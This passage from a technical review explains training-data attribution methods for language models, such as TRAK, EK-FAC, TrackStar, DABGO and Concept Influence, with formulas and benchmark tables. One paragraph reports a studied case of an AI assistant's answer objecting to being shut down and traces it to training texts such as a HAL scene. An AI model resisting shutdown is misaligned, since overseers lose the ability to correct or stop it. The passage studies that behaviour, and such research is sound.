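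*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that unusual documents with very large gradients also receive too much credit.

### TRAK shortens the gradients

A gradient has one number for every parameter, so storing a full gradient for each document is impractical. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter vector $\phi$. Dot products between these short vectors approximate those between the full gradients, and the error shrinks as $\phi$ gets longer.

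TRAK then treats the model as a logistic regression with $\phi$ as its input, because statisticians already have a good formula for removing one example from a logistic regression. In the notation of Yu and colleagues, and leaving out a small damping term, the score is

$$
\text{TRAK}(d) \;=\; (1-\bar p_d)\; \phi_q^\top \,(\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\, \phi_d
$$

The matrix $\Phi$ stacks the short vectors of all the documents. The Hessian is replaced by $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which has only as many rows as $\phi$ has entries. The term $\bar p_d$ is the average probability that the model gives to the document's tokens, so a document that the model already predicts well gets a lower score.

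In 2023, Park and colleagues found that TRAK, averaged over a handful of trained models, could match surrogates fitted to thousands of retrained models while running 100 to 1,000 times as fast. Those tests used an image classifier and BERT.

Chang and colleagues found that TRAK did much worse when it had to search more text. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the rank of the first text that states the fact. TRAK's score fell from 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per question to 0.001 when the candidates were all 19.6 million sentences in the dataset.

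### EK-FAC approximates the curvature

Grosse and colleagues keep the gradients at full size and simplify $G_\ell$ instead. They start from two smaller matrices for each layer. One, $A$, records how the entries of the layer's input vectors vary together, and the other, $S$, does the same for the gradients at its output. If inputs and output gradients vary independently, then

$$
G_\ell \;\approx\; A \otimes S
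$$

Here $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Inverting $A$ and $S$ separately is enough to invert their product. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, $G_\ell$ would have about 280 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have 16.8 million each.

This approximation is called K-FAC. EK-FAC improves on it by measuring the variance of the gradients along each direction that $A$ and $S$ define. Grosse and colleagues applied it to the MLP layers of models with up to 52 billion parameters and treated the attention layers as fixed.

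Once the curvature is tractable, the document gradients become the bottleneck. Calculating them for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as training the model. One remedy is to calculate gradients only for 10,000 candidate texts chosen by keyword matching, but this can miss documents that share few words with the answer. The other is to compress the questions' gradients so that dozens fit in memory, then process those questions in a single pass over the corpus.

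In one of the answers studied, an AI assistant objected to its users shutting it down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks the crew to stay.

Word order also mattered. A text had a significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. This suggests that "Norway was the childhood home of Edith Marlow" would do little to help a model complete "Edith Marlow grew up in".

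### LoGra and TrackStar

The matrix used for a random projection can be too large. Reducing the gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs to 256 numbers takes a random matrix with 4.3 billion entries. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) proposed a method called LoGra as a step towards paying the providers of training data. LoGra projects the vectors $a_t$ and $g_t$ before forming their outer product. If each vector is reduced to 16 numbers, the outer product still has 256, but the two projection matrices together have only about 131,000 entries. LoGra then corrects for curvature in this smaller space.

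TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. For any text $z$, it computes

$$
G(z) \;=\; R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(d) \;=\; \frac{G(d)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(d)\rVert \,\lVert G(q)\rVert}
$$

$V$ holds the typical squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimizer already estimated during training. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating the dot product. $P$ is a random projection to 65,536 numbers. $R$ stands in for the Hessian. Each side of the dot product contains $R^{-1/2}$, so the product contains $R^{-1}$.

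Part of $R$ comes from the training texts and part from the questions. The part from the questions reduces the weight of whatever all the questions share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". Without this part, many top-ranked texts merely resembled the question template.

Chang and colleagues tested each piece by ranking the 19.6 million sentences with an 8-billion-parameter model. Recall@10 is the share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten. The last column shows how much the answer's probability rose, on average, when the model trained for one more step on a top-ten sentence:

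| Method | Recall@10 | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.773 | 0.41 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Dot product, as in TracIn with one checkpoint | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| Dot product, gradients scaled to length one | 0.358 | 0.65 |
| The same with $R$ from training texts, as in LoGra | 0.399 | 0.85 |
| The same with $R$ and $V$ | 0.406 | 0.87 |
| TrackStar | 0.496 | 0.90 |

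Most of the improvement in recall came from scaling the gradients to length one. Training on sentences that stated the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, less than training on TrackStar's choices did.

On the full training corpus, TrackStar's Recall@10 was 0.515. Some of the texts it ranked first supported the answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top text said he was born in Amsterdam. Others were wrong. For "Cadillac was formed in the city of", the top text was a podcast listing about 1990s nostalgia. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages add up many weak token scores, a problem that Yu and colleagues later studied directly.

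### What each method stores

The methods differ most in the work they leave for each new question:

| Method | Replacement for the Hessian | Stored for each document | Main work for a new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | None | Nothing, or a gradient per checkpoint | A query gradient per checkpoint, plus any document gradients not in storage |
| TRAK | One matrix of projected gradients | One short vector per trained model | A query gradient per trained model |
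| EK-FAC | Two matrices per layer, with corrected variances | Nothing | A query gradient and a gradient for every candidate document |
| LoGra | One small matrix per layer | A short vector per layer | One query gradient |
| TrackStar | Optimizer statistics and $R$ | 65,536 numbers | One query gradient, and a new $R$ for a new type of question |

Storing the vectors saves computation but takes a lot of space. TrackStar's index for 365 million passages filled 87 terabytes, and longer vectors would still have improved the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

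Model size is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran several gradient methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four GPUs. Each run scored only 512 training texts, so searching a full corpus for a model of that size would still take far more computation.

### DABGO trains on the answer

The influence formula gives the same number if the document and the answer are swapped, because the Hessian is symmetric. One can therefore train the model on the answer and see which documents it affects, instead of estimating how each document would change the answer. Some researchers call this symmetry the mirrored influence hypothesis.

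Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use this idea in a method called DABGO:

1. Copy the model and take ten training steps that make the answer more likely. Call the new parameters $\theta_-$, since the loss on the answer goes down.
2. Copy the original model again and take ten steps that make the answer less likely. Call these parameters $\theta_+$.
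3. Compute the loss of every training text under both models.
4. Rank the texts by $\lvert L(d,\theta_-) - L(d,\theta_+)\rvert$.

The steps move the parameters by a small multiple of $F^{-1}\nabla L(q)$. The matrix $F$ measures how strongly each parameter affects the loss on the training texts, so parameters that affect the loss on many texts move less. To first order, the difference between the two losses is proportional to $\nabla L(q)^\top F^{-1}\nabla L(d)$, which is the influence function with $F$ in place of the Hessian.

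DABGO needs only two forward passes per training text and no document gradients. But it has to repeat them for each new answer, so a corpus of 365 million passages requires 730 million forward passes per answer. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so a text that made the answer less likely can rank first.

The tests used two small GPT-2-style models. One had trained on Wikipedia abstracts, and the other on books from Project Gutenberg, where the question was whose writing style the model had picked up. For each method, Berdoz and colleagues took one training step on the top-ranked texts and measured the change in the answer's probability, up or down, as a percentage of its original value. Gecko, one of the baselines, compares texts by meaning:

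| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

DABGO did best when the test used ten texts, and BM25 or Gecko did best when it used one. TrackStar performed close to random, though it ran without the part of $R$ that comes from the questions. Using both directions worked better than using either alone. For the top three Wikipedia texts, the full method scored 101.2, compared with 83.4 for only making the answer less likely and 22.5 for only making it more likely.

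This test suits DABGO particularly well because DABGO uses a similar procedure in reverse. DABGO takes training steps on the answer and measures the effect on the documents, whereas the test takes a training step on the documents and measures the effect on the answer. Both ignore the sign of the effect. In a more independent check, Berdoz and colleagues removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked texts for a few Gutenberg answers and trained new models from scratch. Removing the texts ranked highest by DABGO raised the loss on the answers more than removing those ranked highest by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar.

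### Comparing representations

Comparing hidden states is much simpler than using gradients. Representation similarity (RepSim) runs the trained model on each training document and keeps the final-layer hidden state of the last token. It does the same for the question, then ranks the documents by the cosine similarity between their hidden states and the question's. It computes no gradients and stores only one vector of a few thousand entries per document.

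RepSim performed poorly in every setting that Yu and colleagues tried on their CATT benchmark. One likely reason is that the model uses the last token's final hidden state to predict the next token, so that state may contain little information about a fact stated earlier in the document.

Similarity also has no direct connection to training. The model can compute a hidden state for a document it never trained on, and that document could rank first. Influence functions can also score an unseen document, but that score estimates the effect of training on it.

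### Concept Influence targets a direction

Sometimes people want to know which documents gave a model a general habit, such as flattering its users. A single flattering answer is a poor query for this, because its gradient also reflects the topic and the wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction $v$ in the hidden states of one layer that represents the habit. If $a(x)$ is the model's activation on a test prompt $x$, the score is the influence of a document on $v \cdot a(x)$:

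$$
\text{score}(d) \;=\; -\,\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(d)
$$

The minus sign is there because $v \cdot a(x)$ is a quantity to raise, like the log-probability, and not a loss. This still requires a gradient and a Hessian, but Kowal and colleagues simplify it in stages:

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats all parameters as equally easy to move.
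2. Drop the terms that link activations to parameters. This leaves $-\,v\cdot\nabla_a L(d)$, which measures whether lowering the loss on the document would push its activations along $v$.
3. Replace that push with the difference between the activations for the document's own response and for the response the model would have written. The result is called the projection difference.
4. Leave out the model's response, which gives $v \cdot a(d)$, the vector filter.

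The last two steps are rough. The vector filter gives a high score to any document that strongly activates the direction, even if the model already writes that way and would learn nothing from it.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each a mixture of normal examples and harmful or faulty ones. They ranked the examples by their contribution to a trait, removed the highest-ranked, and trained again. Another language model then scored the new models' answers for the trait. For the trait "evil", removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest worked better on all four datasets than removing those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest.

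The vector filter was about 20 times as fast, taking 57 seconds instead of 1,170 for 1,000 examples. It did well when the training examples resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely when they didn't, as with wrong solutions to maths problems. But it had the best result on a set of real conversations. Training on the 5% it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following benchmark score as training on all of them, and an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3.

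Concept Influence requires a direction to target, and nobody is likely to have one for a fact such as where Edith Marlow grew up.

### SteerFuse scores documents for a single answer

SteerFuse, which Li and colleagues introduced in *DataDignity*, uses hidden states to find the documents behind a particular answer. It tests whether pushing the model's hidden states towards those of a document would make the answer more likely.

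1. Run the model on each document and average the hidden states of its tokens at one layer. Store the result as the document vector $v_D$. Long documents get a vector for each chunk, and the best chunk sets the score.
2. For each token $y_i$ of the answer, look up the row $W_{y_i}$ of the model's output matrix. The dot product of this row with the final hidden state is the token's logit. Add up the rows to get a vector for the answer.
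3. Compute the cosine similarity between the answer vector and each document vector.
4. Combine this score with one from SBERT, a separate model that compares the meanings of texts.

The justification for the first three steps is a first-order estimate like the one for ablations. Let $h_i$ be the hidden state from which the model predicts $y_i$. Replacing it with $(1-\alpha)h_i + \alpha v_D$ mixes in a little of the document, and the answer's log-probability rises by about

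$$
\alpha \sum_i g_i \cdot (v_D - h_i)
$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability at $h_i$. The part with $h_i$ is the same for every document, so only $\sum_i g_i \cdot v_D$ affects the ranking. At the final layer, the gradient has an exact form:

$$
g_i \;=\; W_{y_i} - \sum_w p(w)\, W_w
$$

SteerFuse keeps the first term and drops the second, which is the probability-weighted average of the rows for all possible next tokens. This avoids a large calculation but can lose information about how the candidates differ. If the only candidates are "Norway", with a probability of 0.9, and "Sweden", with 0.1, the exact gradient is $0.1\,(W_{\text{Norway}} - W_{\text{Sweden}})$, which favours documents that point to Norway over Sweden. The shortcut uses only $W_{\text{Norway}}$, so if the two rows are similar, a document about Sweden will score almost as well as one about Norway.

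Even an exact calculation would describe the effect of changing hidden states while the model answers, not the effect of having trained on the document. Li and colleagues say a high rank is evidence of support but shouldn't count as proof of cause.

### The FakeWiki test

Li and colleagues tested SteerFuse on FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, along with rewritten versions and the anti-documents that omit or change the key facts. They trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the collection and asked them short questions about it. They asked each question in its plain form and in four altered forms that were harder to match to the source by wording.

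They compared SteerFuse with eleven text-retrieval methods and with a ranker that they trained for the task. The average Recall@10 scores, in percent, were:

| Method | Plain questions | All five forms |
|---|---|---|
| Best retrieval method for each model and form | 55.7 | 37.3 |
| SteerFuse | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| Trained ranker | 77.2 | 52.2 |

SteerFuse combines activations with text retrieval by SBERT, so its score doesn't show how well activations work alone. On average, it beat the better of its two components by only 2.0 points, and about 96% of the benefit of combining them came from SBERT. When Li and colleagues tuned the mixture, SBERT usually received most of the weight. Activations made a clear difference on only one of the altered forms, where they added about 7.5 points.

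The size of SteerFuse's lead over plain retrieval is also puzzling. On plain questions, SteerFuse and SBERT scored almost the same with five of the nine models, including 70.9 for both with Qwen2.5-7B. With the other four, SteerFuse scored about twice as high, for example 76.4 against 39.7 with Qwen3-8B. This doubling seems hard to reconcile with an average gain of 2.0 points over the better component, unless the SBERT scores inside SteerFuse differ from those in the baseline.

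The trained ranker learned from answers covering 80% of the articles and was tested on the rest. It used hidden states, SBERT vectors or both, whichever worked best for each model, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of activations either. SBERT vectors were the strongest input on plain questions. But on the altered form where activations had helped SteerFuse, hidden states gave more than three times the recall of SBERT vectors. This is the study's best evidence that a model's activations can help find a source when the wording doesn't.

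## Choosing layers and combining their scores

Most attribution methods use only some of a model's layers, partly to save memory. For a single weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs, storing the gradients of 4,500 training documents at 16-bit precision takes about 150 gigabytes, and a large model has many such matrices. Recomputing the gradients for each question saves the space but takes time. Leaving out a layer can also improve the ranking if its scores have little to do with which sources matter, because those scores add noise to the total.

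The choice of layers matters because their scores often differ. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) compared different layers' scores for the same training examples. The layers fell into early, middle and late groups. Scores agreed within each group but only weakly between groups, so a ranking based on the last layers may be quite different from one based on the first.

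### The case for the embedding layer

For a long time, researchers usually scored training data using the last layer because it has few parameters. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued for using the model's first layer instead, the embedding layer, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary.

"First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence" bases its argument on what it calls the cancellation effect. One training example may push a weight up while another pushes it down. If the pushes nearly cancel, training hardly moves the weight, but each example still has a large gradient for it. TracIn multiplies gradients, so a weight that barely changed can give many examples large positive or negative scores. These scores can hide meaningful differences between examples.

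To measure the effect for a set of weights $W$, Yeh and colleagues compare the total size of the pushes with the distance the weights moved:

$$
C(W) \;=\; \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c\, \lVert \nabla_W L(d_i, W_c) \rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \rVert}
$$

Here $c$ runs over saved checkpoints and $i$ over training examples, and $\eta_c$ is the step size. Suppose a single step of size 0.1 uses four examples. If their gradients for one weight are all 1, the sizes of their pushes add up to 0.4 and the weight moves by 0.4, so the ratio is 1. If the gradients are 5, −5, 5 and −4, the sizes add up to 1.9 but the weight moves by only 0.1, so the ratio is 19.

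Yeh and colleagues first looked at biases, the constants a layer adds regardless of its input. They used a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic. Only 102 of its 21,222 parameters outside the embedding layer were biases. The biases' gradients were, in total, about as large as those of all the other weights, but training moved the biases only about a sixth as far.

They then removed the training examples that TracIn ranked as most helpful for a test example, retrained the network and measured the change in its output for the correct class. That output fell by an average of 0.036 when the scores included the biases and 0.065 when they didn't.

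The same reasoning applies to late layers. These layers use features that many examples share, so different examples have similar gradients. The average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. The table shows the cancellation ratio for each layer and the change in the correct class's output after removing the examples that the layer's scores marked as most helpful or most harmful:

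| Layer used for scores | Cancellation ratio | Helpful examples removed | Harmful examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (embedding) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

Good scores should give a large negative number in the third column and a large positive one in the fourth. The two layers with low ratios did better than the two with high ratios, though four layers of one small network are not much evidence. Using all the layers worked about as well as using the embedding layer alone.

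An embedding layer's gradient is zero for every token that a text doesn't contain, so a training example's score comes entirely from the tokens it shares with the test example. But the gradient also depends on context, because it reaches the embedding layer through all the later layers. In one test, the word "not" contributed 0.34 to the score when two sentence pairs both used it as a negation and had the same label. It contributed −0.05 when one of the pairs used "not only" instead. Texts with no words in common can still get a nonzero score because they share the start and end markers that the model adds to every text.

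On BERT, the embedding layer did much better than the last layer. Removing the examples it ranked as most helpful lowered the output for the correct class by 0.100 on toxic comments and 0.166 on news topics, compared with 0.013 and 0.021 for TracIn on the last layer.

These BERT tests compared the embedding layer only with methods that use the last layer, so they don't show whether a middle layer would have done even better. Yeh and colleagues also warned that their finding about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text.

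### A counterexample

Vitel and Chhabra prove that including a weight with extreme cancellation can make scores more useful. Suppose a mislabelled example has gradients of −1 and −5 for two weights, and a correctly labelled example has gradients of 2 and 5. The gradients for the second weight cancel exactly, so its cancellation ratio is infinite, while the ratio for the first weight is 3.

Suppose a test example's gradient is 1 for both weights. With the first weight alone, TracIn gives the mislabelled example −1 and the correct one 2, a gap of 3. With both weights, the scores are −6 and 7, a gap of 13. According to the theorem, adding the second weight widens the gap for at least one test example. The proof assumes that the two weights' gradients have the same sign for at least one test example.

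The theorem doesn't show that such weights usually help, and Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that they can also narrow the gap. It also doesn't account for which example scores higher. If the test example's gradient for the second weight were −1, the mislabelled example would score 4 and the correct one −3. The gap of 7 would still be wider than 3, but the ranking would be wrong.

Their measurements are stronger evidence against using cancellation to choose layers. They calculated the ratio at a single checkpoint and compared it with a model's accuracy after using the scores to clean its training data. Across models and methods, the correlation ranged from −0.4 to 0.3 and was mostly close to zero. The embedding layer had the lowest ratio in the three models for which they report it, but it wasn't consistently the best layer to use.

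### Tests on four models

The accuracy figures come from an experiment on finding mislabelled training examples:

1. Take eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with up to 4,500 training examples each. Flip 20% of the labels at random.
2. Fine-tune a model on this data with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the attention layers and leaves the original weights alone. Train a classification head on top.
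3. Score each training example by its average influence on 500 validation examples, using one part of the model at a time. The parts are the embedding layer, each quarter of the attention layers, and the classification head.
4. Remove the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, fine-tune again and measure accuracy on 500 test examples.

Vitel and Chhabra repeated this with ten random seeds for RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters) and for Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They used TracIn with one checkpoint, a version of it called Cosine that scales gradients to length one, and DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions.

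The table gives win rates for TracIn, the method that Yeh and colleagues had used. A win rate is the share of comparisons with other parts of the model, on the same dataset and seed, in which a part's scores led to higher accuracy:

| Part of the model | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Embedding layer, top ten tokens only | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
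| First quarter of attention layers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The classification head was the worst choice, or tied for worst, in every column, so Yeh and colleagues were right about the end of the model. The version in the second row, which they also proposed, keeps only the ten tokens with the largest gradients. It did well on Llama and Mistral, but early or middle attention layers were slightly better on Mistral and clearly better on Qwen.

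The other two methods had similar results on the larger models. On Mistral, DataInf did best with the second quarter of the layers and Cosine with the first. On RoBERTa, both did best with later layers, DataInf with the last quarter and Cosine with the third. For most tasks on Mistral, accuracy was 10% to 15% higher with the best layers than with the worst.

The embedding layer may have been at a disadvantage in Vitel and Chhabra's tests because they kept the embeddings fixed during fine-tuning and computed gradients for them only to score the examples. In the main tests by Yeh and colleagues, training changed the embeddings too.

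On Llama, no method with averaged scores beat removing 30% of the examples at random. In the main comparison, random removal and the best method, DataInf on layers 4 to 7, both had a win rate of 0.64. Many mislabelled examples had very high influence scores instead of low ones, so the filter kept them.

A later attempt did beat random removal on Llama. It used Cosine on a single LoRA matrix in layer 8 or 9, and combined the scores by voting instead of averaging. But Vitel and Chhabra picked the layers that had been best at finding the flipped labels in the same datasets, so this result may be too favourable.

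A layer that is good for finding mislabelled examples could still be poor for ranking the sources of an answer. Filtering depends on the bottom of the list being right when averaged over hundreds of validation examples, while tracing an answer depends on the top of the list being right for that one answer.

A further experiment, closer to ranking sources, tested whether training examples from the same category as a test question ranked highly. It used instruction datasets without false labels, covering grammar and maths problems. The methods included EK-FAC and RepSim, which compares hidden states. Early layers did badly with both Qwen and Mistral, and the last layers usually did worse than those just before them. The best layer varied but was generally between 20 and 24. Mistral has 32 layers, so this is well past the first half, where the mislabelled examples had been easiest to find. The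 target was still a whole category of examples rather than the document behind a particular answer.

### Averaging, ranking and voting

A method that uses several layers usually adds up or averages their scores, and both give the same ranking. But some layers can have much larger scores than others, and then the layer with the largest scores decides the result. This seems to have happened when Vitel and Chhabra averaged TracIn scores over all of Mistral's layers. On each of the eight datasets, accuracy was within about one percentage point of what the classification head alone gave.

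They propose two alternatives that ignore the size of the scores. Rank gives each example a point for every example that it beats within a layer, then adds up the points over the layers. Vote counts only the top $k$ places in each layer:

$$
\text{Vote}(d) \;=\; \sum_{\ell} \max\big(k - r_\ell(d),\, 0\big)
$$

where $r_\ell(d)$ is the number of examples ahead of $d$ in layer $\ell$. First place is worth $k$ votes, second place $k-1$, and so on down to zero. Vitel and Chhabra were looking for examples to remove, so they gave the votes to the lowest scores. To rank sources, you would give them to the highest scores, as in this invented case with four documents, three layers and $k=2$:

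| Document | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Average | Rank | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.0 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 29 | 10.0 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 | 0 |

The average puts C first because C scored 29 in layer 3. Rank and Vote put B first because it came first or second in every layer, and they would do so even if that score of C's were 2,900. Document A's last place in layer 3 lowers its score under Rank, but under Vote it counts no worse than third place would.

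Ignoring the size of a score can also be a mistake. If the model uses the fact in question in layer 3, the score of 29 may be the only informative number in the table.

The two rules had very different effects on different methods. These are the win rates for Mistral when Vitel and Chhabra compared every combination of method, layers and rule with every other, so they aren't comparable with the earlier table. Random removal had a win rate of 0.43:

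| Part of the model | TracIn, average | TracIn, Rank | TracIn, Vote | Cosine, average | Cosine, Rank | Cosine, Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| First quarter | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Second quarter | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Third quarter | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Last quarter | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
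| Classification head | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| All layers | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Voting greatly improved TracIn and made the choice of layers matter much less. DataInf benefited in the same way, rising from 0.57 to 0.84 with the first quarter of the layers. Voting almost always made Cosine worse. With the second quarter of the layers, it lowered accuracy on film-review sentiment from 88.9% to 76.4%. Cosine scores always lie between −1 and 1, so large scores were already less of a problem.

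The results were more mixed on the smaller models. On Llama, voting improved results on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but worsened them on grammatical acceptability and duplicate questions. On RoBERTa, voting helped TracIn most and again worsened results on grammatical acceptability.

Much of the improvement probably comes from combining validation examples rather than layers. In these experiments, every validation example voted separately in every layer, and both rules left out the validation examples that the model got wrong. Voting raised the classification head's win rate with TracIn from 0.27 to 0.75 even though the head has almost no layers to combine, so most of that gain must come from combining hundreds of validation examples. When you rank the sources of a single answer, you can combine only the layers and the answer's tokens, so voting may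 help much less.

### Layers in hidden-state methods

Studies of hidden states don't point to a single best layer either. When Phukan and colleagues traced copied text, the best layer depended on the model and on whether the same words appeared in several passages.

In *I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering*, Goloviznina and Kotelnikov (2024) looked at which layers separate correct answers from wrong ones. They used three 7-billion-parameter models with 32 layers each and 200 questions about Russian texts. Each question had five correct and five wrong answers. For each answer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and those of the other answers.

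The difference between the two groups was most often largest in layers 12 to 16. But no single layer was best for more than 53 of the 200 questions, so any fixed layer would not have been the best choice for most questions. This is only indirect evidence about attribution, because the models hadn't written the answers, and a layer that separates right from wrong answers may not be the best for matching an answer to its source.

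### A different layer for each token

Another option is to choose the layer separately for each token. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) do this in *ScopeSAE* to train sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each token, they compute gradient times activation for the next token's log-probability at every candidate layer and pick the layer with the highest result. They also standardise the results across layers, but this can't change which layer is highest.

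In a version of Llama-3.2-1B with layers 3 to 11 as candidates, the choices were spread widely. Layer 11 was chosen most often, at 17.8%, and every other layer had at least 8%. For features that represent a concept across different words, about 75% of the choices fell on layers 3 to 5, contrary to the common view that early layers deal with wording and later ones with meaning.

The choice of layer depended heavily on how Zeng and colleagues measured a layer's importance. When they set a token's whole hidden state to zero and measured the damage, they chose layer 3 every time, because zeroing an early state disrupts everything computed from it later. When they removed only what each layer added, their choices were spread across layers again, much as with gradients.

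The three approaches were compared by replacing the chosen hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The average next-token loss fell by 0.197 with the gradient method and by 0.117 with the method that removes what each layer added, but rose by 0.107 with the zeroing method.

These experiments don't rank sources, and using a different layer for each token would create a new problem. A score of 3 from layer 4 may not mean the same thing as a score of 3 from layer 11, so a method would have to put the scores on a common scale before adding them.

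### Checking a choice of layers

The best layers depend on the model, the method and the task, so it makes sense to test a few options. For passages in a prompt, you can compute each layer's LDS on some sample prompts. You can use the same set of passage removals for every layer, because the removals don't depend on any layer's scores. AT2 uses such removals to learn a coefficient for each attention head.

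For training documents, you can fine-tune a model on documents with invented facts and see which layers give the best Recall@k. For cleaning a dataset, Vitel and Chhabra suggest the noise detection rate, which is the share of mislabelled examples that the filter would remove. Suppose you flip 900 of 4,500 labels, and the filter removes the 1,350 lowest-scoring examples. If 540 of the mislabelled examples are among those removed, the noise detection rate is 60%, compared with 30% for random scores.

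Measuring the rate doesn't require retraining the model on the filtered data. With averaged scores, the rate's correlation with accuracy after retraining was between 0.4 and 0.7. With voting, the correlation was as high as 0.9 on Mistral, but only 0.2 for Cosine on Llama. The rate is therefore reasonable for ruling out bad layers but unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

The questions used to choose the layers should be separate from those used to report how well the method works. Otherwise, a choice that did well by luck will look better than it is. Including random scores in the comparison also helps, since the results for Llama would have looked reasonably good without them. If the method averages over layers, comparing the typical size of each layer's scores will show whether one layer determines the ranking.

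## From token scores to a score for each source

A method that scores tokens still has to combine those scores before it can rank sources. It can add up a source's token scores, average them, or average only the k highest (the top-k rule). The choice can decide the ranking, as it does for three invented documents:

- **Peak** has ten tokens. One scores 5.0 and the other nine score 0.1 each.
- **Plateau** has ten tokens that all score 0.8.
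- **Snippet** has only three tokens, which all score 1.0.

| Document | Sum | Mean | Top token | Mean of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 5.9 | 0.59 | 5.0 | 1.73 |
| Plateau | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Snippet | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The sum ranks Plateau first, the mean ranks Snippet first, and the top token ranks Peak first. Of the two ten-token documents, Peak and Plateau, the sum and the mean both rank Plateau higher. Averaging the top k tokens ranks Peak above Plateau up to k = 6, ties them at k = 7, and ranks Plateau higher from k = 8.

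The sum has the best theoretical case because in first-order estimates, including influence functions, the token scores add up to the estimated effect of the whole source. The mean is the estimated effect per token. A top-k score assumes that a few tokens hold the evidence and the rest are noise, which is plausible for a fact stated once in a long article but not for a writing style that shows in every sentence. Unlike the sum, it doesn't estimate the effect of removing anything.

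Top-k also has a length bias. If token scores were pure noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of ten scores would average 1.54 and the highest of 100 would average 2.51. An irrelevant long document would therefore tend to outrank an irrelevant short one.

### Positive and negative scores

Suppose a fourth library passage wrongly states that Edith Marlow grew up in Sweden. For the answer "Norway", its key tokens might score 1, −6 and 1, and passage B's might score 0.5, 4 and 0.5. Summing the signed scores gives −4 for the Sweden passage and 5 for B, so B ranks first. Summing the absolute values gives 8 and 5, so the Sweden passage ranks first even though it made the answer less likely. Setting negative scores to zero before summing gives 2 and 5, which puts B first again but makes the Sweden passage look like weak support.

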